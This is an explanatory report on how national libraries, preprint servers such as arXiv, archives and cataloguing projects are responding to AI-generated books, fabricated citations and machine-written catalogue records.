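Staff time is expensive for both libraries. If a cataloguer spent 15 minutes on each of the 9,000 titles, the job would take 2,250 hours, more than a full-time employee works in a year. Readers would also have to search through thousands of near-identical books, and the collection would be less useful as data. The Korean library is releasing text for AI training, so if its collection fills with machine-written books, they could end up being used to train other AI models.

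These costs are a good reason not to treat every AI-generated book like a new work of scholarship, but a weaker reason not to keep the files at all. At very little expense, a library could store an e-book with the publisher's metadata, mark it as unchecked and leave it out of ordinary searches.

Compensation makes this harder in South Korea. The library must pay fairly for deposited books that are on sale, so the simplest way to avoid buying a worthless e-book is to refuse it. But the rules already let the review committee set a different amount when the market price would be unreasonable. For an e-book that nobody has bought, a token payment might be fair. The library could then keep the book as evidence without giving anyone a reason to produce more like it.

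### Keeping a sample

A library could keep a sample where keeping everything costs too much, as with printed books. It would record the title, named author, publisher and ISBN of every book from a mass producer but store only some of them.

The Korean library already does something similar with websites. Under its 2022 guidelines, it copies the whole national web once a year, three levels deep, to record what was there. It goes five levels deep for sites that curators consider important and often copies them more frequently, saving news sites every month.

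For books, staff should pick most of the sample at random. If they kept only the funniest or worst examples, later researchers would get a distorted picture of what these publishers produced. A random sample of 400 of Luminary's 9,000 titles would let a researcher estimate, to within about five percentage points, what share had invented authors or repeated text. Staff could add books that had attracted attention, such as one at the centre of a court case, as long as they recorded which ones they had chosen deliberately.

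A sample's main weakness is that it can't help someone who needs a book the library didn't keep. The reader harmed by bad medical advice has less than a one in twenty chance of finding the book among those 400. A library should therefore sample only what it can't afford to store. The best candidates are printed books that also exist as e-books, because the library can decline the printed copy and still keep the e-book.

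The library would also need a rule for deciding which publishers to sample. If it guessed which books were AI-generated, it could wrongly exclude honest authors from the national collection. A threshold based on volume, such as 1,000 new titles a year, would be easier to apply, with an exemption for publishers whose books the committee had examined and found worth keeping in full. Mass producers could evade the threshold by dividing their lists among several companies, but they would have little reason to if the library no longer paid for unsold books.

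## Research repositories and references to works that do not exist

Research repositories don't pay for deposits, so a one-click publisher couldn't earn money from them as it could from the National Library of Korea. But posting a paper is free, and a long list of papers can help a researcher get a job or a grant. ArXiv is the largest preprint server, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. It holds nearly three million papers, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Writing on arXiv's behalf in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that the site received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly twice as many as two years earlier. The previous doubling took eight years.

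Some of the new papers cite works that don't exist. A chatbot makes up the reference, an author leaves it in, and it can then turn up in search indexes, in other people's papers and in enquiries to archivists.

### What arXiv's moderators check

ArXiv's moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in the subjects they cover. Before a paper goes online, they check its category and scholarly form, and whether it is original and substantial enough to interest specialists. They can reject a paper that repeats the author's earlier work, or one in which they notice plagiarism or falsified results.

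Research repositories leave the methods and argument to peer review, and they don't give authors feedback. Neither repository screening nor peer review reliably includes looking up the references, and a made-up reference looks ordinary because it has plausible authors, a real journal and a sensible title.

ArXiv allows authors to use AI, but they must report any significant use and can't list a program as an author. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all its contents, including any false references generated by a tool such as ChatGPT.

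Mistakes are hard to undo once arXiv has announced a paper, because it then treats the paper as part of the permanent scholarly record. arXiv can withdraw the paper or add a comment, but it considers complete removal only if the submitter had no legal right to post it.

### New rules from October 2025

ArXiv first restricted papers that report no new research. Under *Attention Authors*, a notice dated 31 October 2025, its computer science section considers review articles (surveys of other people's work) and position papers (arguments for a view) only after a journal or conference has accepted them following peer review. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. In a statement quoted by 404 Media, arXiv said it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and that language models had made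 them "relatively easy to churn out on demand". It presented the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules.

Reviews were a sensible place to start. They need no experiment or proof, so a chatbot can produce one that looks complete, and their long reference lists give it more chances to invent references. However, a good survey of a fast-moving subject may now appear months late. The rule also relies on journals and conferences to catch what moderators miss. Chesterman and Loy mention an article in a peer-reviewed materials science journal that began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic".

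Since 21 January 2026, arXiv has no longer accepted an institutional email address as a qualification for posting, according to its *latest news* page. First-time authors in every subject now need an endorsement from someone who already posts in the same field. This makes it harder for one person to open many accounts, because each needs a willing endorser.

In February, arXiv began requiring an English version of every paper. Ralph Wijers, chair of its editorial advisory council, told Physics Today that the rule was introduced partly because moderators can't judge papers in languages they can't read. The announcement drew more than 45 opposing comments within several weeks, which arXiv's administrators called record pushback. The rule may increase the amount of AI-assisted text on arXiv, since authors who write poor English will probably use machine translators.

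### A year's suspension for unchecked output

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, then chair of the computer science section, announced a one-year ban on submissions for authors who don't check what a language model has written for them. He wrote in a post quoted by 404 Media that clear evidence of this means "we can't trust anything in" the paper.

arXiv's threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026). Such evidence could be a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, or a leftover chatbot note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. An algorithm identifies suspect papers, and readers can report those it misses. According to Particle News, a moderator then has to document the problem and the section chair has to confirm it, and authors can appeal.

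After the year ends, authors can ask for reinstatement. In some cases, arXiv will then accept only work that has passed peer review at a reputable journal or conference, typically until the authors have submitted three such papers.

ArXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible for a paper, provided they agreed to be on it. Some people add respected names without asking, and Sigurðsson said arXiv would generally refer such cases to the institutions concerned. If somebody posts a bad paper in the name of a physics collaboration with thousands of members, arXiv won't suspend them all. It expects the collaboration to find and discipline the person, whom arXiv may also suspend. Sigurðsson said arXiv had already dealt with several papers posted without a collaboration's approval, some by people who didn't belong to it.

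This penalty is better designed than a ban on AI text because moderators only need to prove that a reference is false or that a chatbot's note was left in the paper, without estimating how much of the paper a model wrote. But it penalizes carelessness rather than worthless research. An author who checks every reference and deletes the chatbot's notes can still submit a machine-written paper with nothing new in it.

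Research integrity specialists welcomed the penalty but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Sigurðsson worries that screening tools, which take a lot of work to test and put into service, soon go out of date as models improve and authors adapt to arXiv's measures.

### The monthly cap

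Since 1 October 2026, each person has been able to submit only two papers per calendar month. According to the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), the cap covers all subjects combined and includes rejected papers, but not papers that a co-author submits. A limit of three papers in process at a time had existed since 2024.

Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write independent papers, and moderators restricted the few people who far exceeded it. AI has removed that limit. She calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv works out good practice and improves its tools. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or more than one for every five papers. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv also complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several articles.

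Gault reports that computer science submissions had increased sixfold in two years. That is hard to reconcile with arXiv's total only doubling, because computer science was already its biggest subject. Avasthi (2026) reports the sixfold increase for the artificial intelligence category alone, which is much more plausible.

Submissions to arXiv kept rising after the cap came in, reaching a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to judge the cap, and the total may be the wrong measure. If most of the growth comes from many people each posting one or two papers, a limit on the most prolific will barely affect the total. The cap could still achieve its main purpose of stopping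 a few people from taking up so much of the moderators' time. Waiting times and the number of support tickets would be better measures of that.

Researchers can also get around the cap by working together. Four colleagues who put each other's names on every paper can submit eight papers a month between them. Endorsement makes it harder to invent colleagues, but it doesn't prevent real ones from doing this.

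### Other repositories: bioRxiv and Zenodo

BioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, screens submissions for plagiarism and asks working scientists to look them over. It is meant for papers that report research results and has long rejected ordinary review articles. ArXiv's computer science section therefore moved closer to bioRxiv's existing rule.

Zenodo, a general repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, takes papers, datasets, slides and software from any registered user and has traditionally published them without a moderator judging whether they are scholarly. This openness is useful to a researcher with a dataset that no journal will publish. Groups on Zenodo can curate their own collections, but a file doesn't have to belong to one.

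Each upload to Zenodo gets a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the item's web page. Like an ISBN, a DOI shows that somebody registered the item, not that anyone checked it. Librarians can catch many invented references because their DOIs lead nowhere, but a machine-written paper uploaded to Zenodo gets a working DOI even if its author and data are invented.

### How much of the literature is machine-written

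In an early study of the problem in 2024, Jutta Haider and three colleagues in Sweden searched Google Scholar, which covers papers from journals, repositories and university websites, for phrases that ChatGPT often produced, such as "as of my last knowledge update". They reported in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that 139 of the 227 papers they examined showed signs of undeclared ChatGPT use. More than half of the 139 were about health, the environment or computing, and many had copies on several sites.

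The study showed that such papers were getting into the index but couldn't show how common they were, because the researchers found only papers that still contained a chatbot's stock phrases. Careful authors remove these phrases, and newer models produce them less often.

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Weixin Liang and colleagues studied about 1.1 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv and the Nature journals, posted or published between January 2020 and September 2024. Like the librarian Andrew Gray before them, they looked for a jump in words that chatbots favour, and used it to estimate how much text a language model had modified. The estimate reached 22% in computer science but only about 9% in mathematics and the Nature journals.

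This method can't identify which papers used AI, and people who read a lot of chatbot prose may start to write like it. Like Gray's figure, the estimate includes papers where a model only polished the English.

The figures for AI-generated papers are much lower. Pangram, the company whose detector Reimers and Waldfogel used on Amazon's e-books, tested all 19,490 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, ICLR 2026. It classified 199 of them, or 1%, as fully AI-generated, and about another 9% as more than half AI text. Reviewers had not yet rejected any of these papers, and machine learning researchers probably use AI more than most researchers do. All of these measurements predate the surge of 2026, so the current shares are probably higher.

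### How many papers cite invented works

Fabricated references are easier to detect than AI prose because someone can look them up. The Next Web reports that 1 paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025, and 1 in 277 in early 2026. According to Particle News, the last figure comes from a Columbia University analysis of biomedical papers, so it does not measure the rate on arXiv, although some reports mentioned it alongside arXiv's penalty.

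A count like this can be too high or too low. Bibliographic databases miss many books, reports and small journals, so a real but obscure work can look invented. A careless author can also garble a real reference so badly that nobody can match it. A reference with a genuine title and the wrong authors, however, may pass as real. The tenfold rise is better evidence than the exact level, because these problems existed in 2023 too and human carelessness is unlikely to have increased that much in three years.

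Peer review does not catch every non-existent reference. *Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 100 of them in papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, one of the most selective machine learning conferences. NeurIPS accepted more than 5,000 papers that year, so fewer than 2% were affected, even if each false reference was in a different paper.

Nearly all references in a typical paper are real, but even these low rates of false references are a burden for a repository. If arXiv's papers had the biomedical rate, about 150 of October's 42,152 submissions would contain a false reference. Every month, moderators would have to document each case before a section chair could confirm the suspension, and appeals would add to the work.

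### How an invented paper gets an index entry

A language model writes references the way it writes everything else, by producing likely words. Asked for sources on school data systems, it may combine the names of two researchers who work on the subject, a journal that publishes on it and a title that sounds like theirs. If someone writing a paper doesn't look the reference up, it goes into the bibliography.

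Google Scholar then indexes the bibliography. When it finds a reference to a work that it can't locate online, it may create an entry from the reference alone, marked "[CITATION]". This is helpful for old books that nobody has scanned, but it also gives an invented article a search result with authors, a date and a count of the papers citing it. The next author searches for the title, sees the entry and copies it. A chatbot with web access can find the same entry, or the papers that cite it, and give someone else the reference with what looks like evidence that the article exists.

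In 2025, Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, found that other people were citing an article called "Education governance and datafication" and attributing it to him and Nelli Piattoeva. The two have written together, but they never wrote that article. Google Scholar nevertheless had an entry for it with dozens of citations. The first citation may have come from a chatbot, or from someone who garbled the title of one of their real papers, and other people then copied the entry.

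An older case shows that most of this chain works without AI. In 2017 Anne-Wil Harzing, who studies citation data, described a nonexistent paper that nearly 400 papers had cited, according to the Web of Science, a leading citation index. The publisher Elsevier had made up the paper, "The art of writing a scientific article" (Van der Geer and two co-authors, 2000), as an example of how to format a reference, and authors who used its template had forgotten to delete the example. Most of the citing papers were from conference proceedings, where editing tends to be light.

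Someone invented Van der Geer's paper once, and it was easy to spot because it appeared in hundreds of unrelated bibliographies. Chatbots can invent a new paper for every question, each with a suitable title and the names of real specialists. Most of these papers will never reach 400 citations, and one with only three citations is much harder to notice.

It is better to stop false references at the indexes than at the repositories, because a false index entry makes every later copy seem more credible. Google Scholar could leave out entries based only on bibliographies unless a library catalogue or a publisher also lists the work. This would exclude some genuine old books and reports, so a clearer warning that nobody has located the work might be fairer.

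### Enquiries at the Red Cross and the Library of Virginia

People who can't find an invented source online often ask a librarian for it. By late 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross was getting enough such requests for its archives in Geneva that it published a notice warning that ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and similar tools could produce false archival references, including catalogue numbers and descriptions of documents that never existed. The Red Cross also told researchers that it isn't necessarily hiding a document just because staff can't find it.

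That reassurance is needed because the archives include records of wars and prisoners. A researcher who has a precise-looking file number and is told that no such file exists could easily suspect a cover-up.

Sarah Falls estimated in *Scientific American* in December 2025 that ChatGPT generates about 15% of the reference questions emailed to the Library of Virginia, the state's library and archive. Falls is in charge of the library's work with researchers. Some of these questions cite books and articles that don't exist, and others cite invented historical documents. The 15% is an estimate by experienced staff, not a count, and covers all questions that seem to come from ChatGPT, including those whose references are real.

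A librarian can usually find out in a few minutes that a cited article does not exist. The DOI may lead nowhere or to another paper. The journal's contents page for that volume is better evidence, because a different article on the cited pages shows that the reference is wrong. If doubt remains, the librarian can check the supposed author's publication list or write to the author.

Falls said that it is much harder to prove that a unique document doesn't exist. Suppose someone asks for a nurse's letter of March 1863, in box 14, folder 3 of a family's papers. If the collection has only nine boxes, the archivist can answer at once. If it has twenty, someone has to fetch the box and read the folder. The letter could also be in the wrong folder, in a part of the collection that nobody has listed yet, or in another archive. Older books may cite it by a number that the archive has since changed.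 If the search fails, the archivist can say only that the staff didn't find the letter.

At a desk that answers 200 emails a month, 15% would be 30 emails. If ten of those cited an invented document and staff took two hours to confirm that each did not exist, they would lose 20 hours a month, or half a working week. The Library of Virginia planned to ask people to check their sources and say when one came from AI, and to warn them that it must limit the time it spends verifying sources.

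A time limit is reasonable, but staff who get used to assuming that an odd reference came from a chatbot may give up on a genuine one. Real archival references are often incomplete or wrong, and finding the document anyway is one of the most useful things an archivist does. Staff could avoid much of this risk by first asking where the person found the reference, because one from a footnote in a 1974 book deserves a longer search than one from a chatbot.

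### Newcomers and honest users of AI

Avasthi, a scientist who disclosed that Claude organised her argument before she revised it, objects that arXiv's cap limits the supply of science to what volunteers have time to moderate. Researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can now get from a question to a result in days, and she considers this human science as long as people choose the questions and judge the results. Rejected papers also count towards the cap, so a researcher who misjudges what arXiv will accept loses half of a month's quota.

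Chesterman and Loy give a reason this matters beyond convenience. Cheap AI tools can help with programming, statistics and experimental design at institutions that can't afford specialists, although most of the tools work best in English and need a reliable internet connection. A researcher at such an institution who can now produce a good paper also has to find an endorser and supply an English version.

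Dietterich replied, in a statement quoted by Gault, that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. Other people's papers can wait "days or weeks as a result". On this view, the cap protects newcomers, who submit few papers but wait in the same queue.

That is a good defence of the cap, because few honest researchers need to submit more than 24 papers a year themselves, and their co-authors can submit others. It is a weaker defence of the endorsement rule, which affects people who have never submitted anything. A doctoral student at a well-known university can ask a supervisor for an endorsement, while an independent researcher may have to write to strangers. ArXiv could reduce the harm by finding endorsers for people who don't know any, but that would take more of volunteers' time.

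Binkyte and colleagues propose that repositories and journals ask for better records. They consider blanket bans counterproductive because bans lead authors to hide their use of AI, and they find ordinary disclosures too vague. "An LLM was used for language editing" doesn't show whether the model also supplied the references. They want authors to keep the model's name and settings, the prompts, the output and a record of what they changed. In their example, one author gives a model a set of references she has read, with her own notes, and asks it to organise them. Another asks a model for the whole literature review and barely checks it. Both could truthfully disclose using AI, but only the first would have a record showing where the references came from.

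Such a record would be most useful when somebody later disputes a reference. It wouldn't help much at intake, because moderators who are already behind have no time to read prompts, and a dishonest author could have a model write the record too. Automatically looking up every reference when an author submits a paper would take less work. The author could correct any that the software couldn't find, or explain that the source is an unpublished letter or an old book. An honest author who had trusted a chatbot too much would then get a warning before facing a year's suspension.

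## Catalogue records written by AI: the Library of Congress and the Bodleian

Libraries can also add unverified content themselves when they use AI to write the catalogue records that readers search. The Library of Congress, the national library of the United States, acquires hundreds of e-books a day and has a large cataloguing backlog. In 2022 it began an experiment to test whether software could help, with an initial budget of $250,000 (Schumann, Kühler and Mergel, *Exploring Computational Descriptions for Metadata Creation for E-Books*, 2026). Libraries around the world reuse its records, so the results matter well beyond the United States.

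### Testing software on 23,000 e-books

The experiment's first phase used about 23,000 e-books, mostly in English, that cataloguers had already described. According to the Library of Congress's *Could Artificial Intelligence Help Catalog Thousands of Digital Library Books?* (2024), about 13,000 came from Cataloging in Publication, a programme in which the library describes books before publication. Most of the rest were open-access books and legal reports.

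The slides in the Library of Congress' *Exploring Computational Description* list five approaches. GROBID extracts bibliographic details from scholarly PDFs, and Annif, from the National Library of Finland, assigns subjects. The contractor also trained two general language-processing toolkits, spaCy and Hugging Face's Transformers, to identify titles and names, and tried a version of spaCy that used each word's position on the page. ChatGPT was released too late for the main test, so GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 were tried only in a small extra test on the first 3,000 words of each book.

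In the second phase, in 2023 and 2024, language models wrote whole MARC records. The Library of Congress's *Toward Piloting Computational Description* lists twelve target fields, including title, author, publication details, ISBN, call number, subjects and genre. The team tried just over 30 combinations of prompts and software, mostly with models from the French company Mistral, whose output was most consistently usable. It then trained one Mistral model further on 1,570 records and tested it on 400 others. The versions with extra training did best on every field.

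The library scored the software by how closely its records matched the cataloguers'. The main measure was the F1 score, which is lowered by both wrong suggestions and missed ones. Suppose a cataloguer gives a book five subject headings and the software suggests four, two of which match. Half the software's suggestions are right (its precision), and it has found 40% of the cataloguer's headings (its recall). F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 + 0.4), or about 44%.

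The library wanted a score of 95%, but only the Library of Congress Control Number, the library's own number for a record, reached it. On subject headings, Annif scored 35% and the language models 26%.

The published figures for titles and authors differ: above 95% in the Library of Congress's executive summary of the first phase, around 85% on its project page, and a typical 65% to 80% in the contractor's slides. This is probably because the tests differed. The second-phase team noted that the earlier metrics came from annotated fragments of books, while its own models had to work from entire e-books, so its figure of about 80% for most fields is a better guide to everyday cataloguing.

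Even that may overstate the models' ability. Many published books print a block of cataloguing data on the copyright page, and the team listed how far the models had relied on it as an open question. The library's records may also have been in the models' original training data. A backlog book with no such block and no record anywhere would be a harder test, and the library most needs help with books of that kind.

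### Why titles came out better than subjects

A title is printed in the book, so the software only has to find it. In the contractor's example, *Little Brazil: an ethnography of Brazilian immigrants in New York City* by Maxine Margolis, that means recognising which words on the title page are the title and which are the author's name.

Cataloguers choose subject headings from an official list, so that every book on a topic has the same heading whatever words its author used. "New York (N.Y.)—Social life and customs" is a suitable heading for *Little Brazil*, even if Margolis never used that phrase. The software has to work out what the book is about and then pick from roughly 450,000 possible headings.

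The model also had few examples of most headings to learn from. The 23,000 e-books carried about 26,000 different headings, of which only about 1,800 appeared three or more times. A model can learn to recognize books on American history from hundreds of examples, but its training data may contain no record for a book on a particular small town or craft.

The contractor cites research in which human experts chose exactly the same subjects only 30% to 50% of the time. Annif's 35% falls within that range, but the comparison overstates its performance, because two cataloguers who differ have usually both made defensible choices, whereas a program's miss may be plainly wrong.

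Having people judge the suggestions avoids this problem. In the first phase, most books received at least one subject heading that reviewers considered correct or acceptable. In the second, reviewers left about 250 comments on headings they had marked "wrong". Common faults were a missing place, a place that included only part of the area the book covers, and the right elements in the wrong order. A cataloguer could fix many of these in seconds, but would first have to read enough of the book to notice them.

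### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Results of AI Experimentation for Cataloging at the Library of Congress*, project leaders Saccucci and Potter (2025) reported accuracy of 99% at best for titles and authors and below 50% for subjects and genres. They concluded that overall performance still fell short of the 95% needed for full automation. A third phase, which began in August 2024, moves the work to the pre-publication stage.

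Han (2026), in *Are AI Models Getting Better at Cataloging?*, gave ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek and Gemini scanned pages from seven publications, then repeated the test eight months later with updated versions. The updated versions did clearly better. They generally wrote "Not Available" where the earlier ones had made something up, and they sometimes explained a doubtful transcription. All four chatbots still had trouble with official subject headings, and their links to author records were unreliable. The test shows what kinds of mistakes persist, but seven publications are too few to show how often they occur.

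These scores probably understate what AI can do now. The Mistral model that the Library of Congress trained was small even by the standards of 2024, and companies have released much stronger models since. Better tools may help as much as better models. Chan (2026, *Grounding AI Subject Cataloguing in Standards and Policy*) describes chatbot headings as "syntactically plausible but policy-invalid" and is experimenting with a system that lets a model look up official headings and consult the cataloguing manual. That seems like the right approach, since human cataloguers rely on the same references.

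Some national libraries already use automatic indexing. The German National Library launched a system based on Annif in April 2022. Among other tasks, it sorts publications into broad subject groups, which is much easier than choosing among hundreds of thousands of subject headings.

### What a plausible mistake does to a search

The second-phase slides include a sample record for *TV Socialism*, a 2016 book by Anikó Imre about television in Eastern Europe. One of the record's five subject headings is "Television broadcasting—History—20th century—Europe, Eastern". Under the Library of Congress's rules, the place should come before "History". A keyword search will still find the book. Someone browsing the alphabetical list of headings won't find this heading with the others on Eastern European broadcasting, but two of the record's other headings should lead them to the book.

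If the model had used "Soviet Union" instead of "Europe, Eastern" throughout, a reader looking for Soviet television would get an unsuitable book, notice the problem and move on. But a student who limited a search to Eastern Europe wouldn't see *TV Socialism*, and would have no way of knowing that anything was missing.

Automatic checks wouldn't catch a real subject heading assigned to the wrong book. Alma, a widely used library management system, has an AI assistant that drafts records. Its maker compares each suggested subject with the official list, according to Ex Libris' *The AI Metadata Assistant in the Metadata Editor*, but this only stops the assistant from inventing headings.

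Summaries carry a different risk because they can make unsupported claims about a book's contents. Alma's assistant accepts up to four files and processes only the first four pages of a PDF, but it can also draw on the model's training data. Given only a title page, it could write that *TV Socialism* is based on interviews with Romanian viewers, whether or not that is true. The book would then appear in searches for Romanian audiences, and a student might repeat the claim in an essay without opening the book.

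A name heading can be wrong even when the information in it is accurate. *Striking the right balance* (Bryant and Dortmund, 2025) describes an AI tool that supplied the heading "Bukowski, Charles, 1920-1994" and labelled it as verified. The dates are correct, but the official heading is just "Bukowski, Charles", and a catalogue that uses both forms may split his books between two lists.

### How copying spreads a mistake

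When a cataloguer at the Library of Congress finishes a record, the library sends it to OCLC, a non-profit that runs WorldCat, a catalogue shared by thousands of libraries. Other libraries then download the record instead of writing their own. This saves a lot of work, but each library has its own copy, and correcting the original doesn't necessarily correct the rest. If 500 libraries had copied the Soviet version of the record for *TV Socialism*, the student would miss the book in all of them.

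OCLC has said it won't stop people from adding AI-generated metadata to WorldCat. Its cataloguing software now suggests subject headings and classification numbers based on WorldCat's records, according to Information Today's *OCLC introduces new AI tools to make cataloging faster and smarter*. If enough libraries copy a mistake, the software could therefore suggest it for the next book on the same topic, much as an invented reference gains credibility once Google Scholar lists it.

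Under Harvard's *Alma AI metadata assistant DRAFT*, every new AI-generated record gets a code that keeps it out of WorldCat until a cataloguer has reviewed it. This is a sensible precaution because Harvard normally sends a record to OCLC only once, so a later correction might never get there.

### Fluent errors in transcriptions

Readers can search the words of a scanned page only if software has turned the image into text. Older character recognition works mainly from the shapes of letters. Given a smudged "burial" in a parish register, it might produce "bur1a|", an obvious error. A language model also predicts which word would fit the sentence, so it might write "baptism", which is harder to recognize as a mistake.

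A search for burials misses the entry whether the transcript reads "bur1a|" or "baptism". But a historian who sees "bur1a|" knows to check the scan, while one who reads "baptism" has no reason to. Transcripts of sound recordings have the same problem. Members of an OCLC working group told Bryant and Dortmund of transcripts in which "MARC" had become "Mark" and "nomen" had become "Newman".

Language models can still make fewer mistakes overall. In *Unlocking the Archives* (2024), the historian Mark Humphries and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on English handwriting from the 18th and 19th centuries. The models got roughly 9% to 16% of words wrong, fewer than Transkribus, a specialist program for handwriting. When the researchers had a model correct a first transcription, it got as few as 3.5% of words wrong.

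At that rate, a 300-word letter would contain about ten wrong words. An error rate counts an obvious error like "bur1a|" and a believable one like "baptism" equally, but ten believable errors could mislead more readers than thirty obvious ones. A library that switches to a language model should therefore keep the scan beside the text. It could also run an older program on the same page and flag the words where the two outputs differ.

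Ex Libris lets cataloguers choose how Alma reads an image. It advises that separate character recognition generally works better for non-Latin scripts, while a language model tends to do better with old German type or a cluttered page, but it gives no measurements to support this.

### Recording that a machine wrote part of a record

MARC has had a place for this information since long before ChatGPT. In *Data Provenance in the MARC 21 Bibliographic Format* (Library of Congress, 2012), the German National Library, the Library of Congress and OCLC proposed a way to record where the data in a field came from. This led to field 883, which a cataloguer or program links to another field in the same record. It shows whether a machine produced the linked field fully, partly or not at all. It can also give the program, the date, the institution responsible and a confidence value from 0 to 1.

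The Library of Congress' *883* (2020), the official definition of the 883 field, gives the example of a book's Dewey number that a program called Classify assigned on 7 April 2012 with a confidence of 0.5. In the record for *TV Socialism*, a library could attach an 883 field to each machine-made heading but not to a title that a cataloguer had typed. The confidence value needs to be read with caution, however, because Bryant and Dortmund list unreliable confidence scores among the faults that metadata managers have noticed in AI tools.

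Much current practice relies on simpler notes. Alma adds a general note on the source of the description, in field 588, to every record its assistant drafts. It also labels every summary as AI-generated in subfield 7 of the summary field, even if the assistant copied the publisher's description, because it may have changed something in copying. The 588 note is easy for a person to read, but by itself it doesn't show which fields the assistant wrote.

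The profession is still settling on rules. The Program for Cooperative Cataloging, the network that decided not to treat AI models as authors, has a separate task group on AI-written metadata. *Assessing the Application of AI and Machine Learning in Cataloging and Metadata* (Chou and Choi, 2025) reported that the group was considering field 588 and subfield 7 but hadn't decided. The group submitted its final report for approval on 16 October 2025, according to the program's wiki. Its guiding principles include human review of AI output and no lowering of existing standards, according to the American Library Association's description of a webinar, *AI in Cataloging and Metadata*. OCLC's cataloguing manual now has its own instructions.

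Deciding when to remove the label is harder. In *Striking the right balance*, James (2025) recommends that libraries record the provenance of *unreviewed* AI output and update it as needed. Under Harvard's draft, cataloguers must verify every element the AI added and remove the 588 note before sharing the record. There is a case for removing the note, because cataloguers have long corrected records copied from other libraries without listing each earlier author, and a permanent warning on a carefully checked record would be misleading.

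But reviewers miss errors. If a library learned in 2028 that one version of a model had regularly confused Eastern Europe with the Soviet Union, it would want to find every record that version had contributed to. It would be better to keep the note of the model's contribution in field 883 and add the name of the institution that checked the record.

Readers see little of this labelling. Alma shows cataloguers unsaved AI suggestions in purple and puts an "AI Generated" badge on the draft, but both disappear when the cataloguer saves the record. Harvard's AI-generated records appear in its public catalogue unless staff suppress them, so readers may find records that nobody has reviewed. Readers see the 588 note only if the library's public display is set up to show it, and catalogues usually hide coded fields such as 883. Libraries that want to label AI-generated books for their patrons have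 been slower to label AI-generated descriptions.

### The Bodleian's principles and Canada's

The Bodleian Libraries (2026), the research libraries of the University of Oxford, set out eight principles in a policy dated 29 September, whereas Harvard's draft consists largely of instructions for one tool. The Bodleian policy covers the collections and their metadata, the services the libraries provide or give access to, and internal work such as purchasing. It applies to public users as well as members of the university.

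The Bodleian promises to put "integrity, provenance and long-term value" first when it considers using AI for its collections. It accepts AI, with "appropriate human oversight", for creating and enriching metadata, for search and for extracting references. It will also try not to make less visible languages, perspectives and communities harder to find. The Library of Congress's results suggest that this risk is real, because a model has the fewest examples to learn from on the rarest subjects.

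The Bodleian won't treat adopting AI as a goal in itself. It will consider alternatives and, where appropriate, let users opt out. Human review should be "proportionate" where AI output could affect collections or services. Someone at a suitable level must be responsible for each significant project.

The Bodleian commits to due diligence on significant partnerships with suppliers. It will consider how dependent it would become on an outside company and how that would affect its data and continuity of service. Where a supplier has built AI into a product, the library will "seek clarity" about who is responsible for what.

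This last point matters because the AI inside a product can change without the library doing anything. Ex Libris warns that its assistant may give different metadata for the same book each time, and that the underlying model may change. In May 2026 the assistant was using an April 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. If a library doesn't know which model wrote which records, it can't tell which ones to recheck when a fault is found. But the Bodleian commits only to asking suppliers for clarity, and a supplier could give a vague answer.

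The Bodleian leaves procedures to separate guidance. Someone will have to decide whether proportionate review of 50,000 machine-written records means reading all of them or one in twenty, and what error rate should stop a project. The Library of Congress's 95% threshold is useful here because it is specific enough for a project to fail it. The Bodleian will review its policy every year.

Library and Archives Canada takes a similar approach in *AI is here and LAC is ready*. Its principles are transparency, fairness, trust and keeping a "human in the loop", and the library plans to improve old metadata and pilot new kinds. It gives less detail than the Bodleian about suppliers but makes a stronger commitment to human judgement and review, which are to remain central to "all decisions that affect access and interpretation". Subject headings affect access, so on a literal reading someone would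 have to review every heading, whereas the Bodleian's wording leaves room for sampling.

Library and Archives Canada also promises to measure and communicate the results of its AI projects. If it publishes error rates, other libraries can learn from its mistakes. It leaves copyright, the definition of creation and the effects of AI on legal deposit for later.

### Imperfect records for items that have none

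Without AI, many items would often have no catalogue record at all. The library of ICAEW, a British accountancy body, holds recordings and archived web pages that had not been catalogued. In *AI powered metadata workflows at ICAEW*, McCarthy explains that staff began with minimal descriptions, found that these weren't good enough to help people find the items, and turned to AI for the backlog.

The size of the workload supports his position. If 300 e-books arrive at a national library each day and a cataloguer needs half an hour for each, the new arrivals alone require 150 hours of work a day, or about 20 full-time cataloguers. An AI-generated record with the right title and author at least lets someone who has heard of the book find it, and a subject heading that is merely too broad is much better than none.

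The argument is weaker for items that already have a good record. By default, Alma's assistant doesn't overwrite a library's existing data, but it can add subject headings to those a cataloguer chose. A wrong heading would appear beside the right ones and look just as official.

It is also weaker for collections that AI handles badly. Muftić, in *Enriching the Invisible*, points out that heritage collections from the Global South often lack good descriptions, and that the available tools were trained mostly on material from elsewhere. One collection he discusses consists of video interviews about people South Africa's apartheid government placed under banning orders. If a model mistranscribed a name, it could attach a banning order to the wrong person, which might well be worse than leaving the interview undescribed for another year.

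New cataloguers have traditionally learned by writing brief records. Bryant and Dortmund report concern among librarians that people who mostly review a machine's work may become worse at spotting its subtle errors. Staff may also never check the backlog records they intend to check later, because new items will keep arriving.

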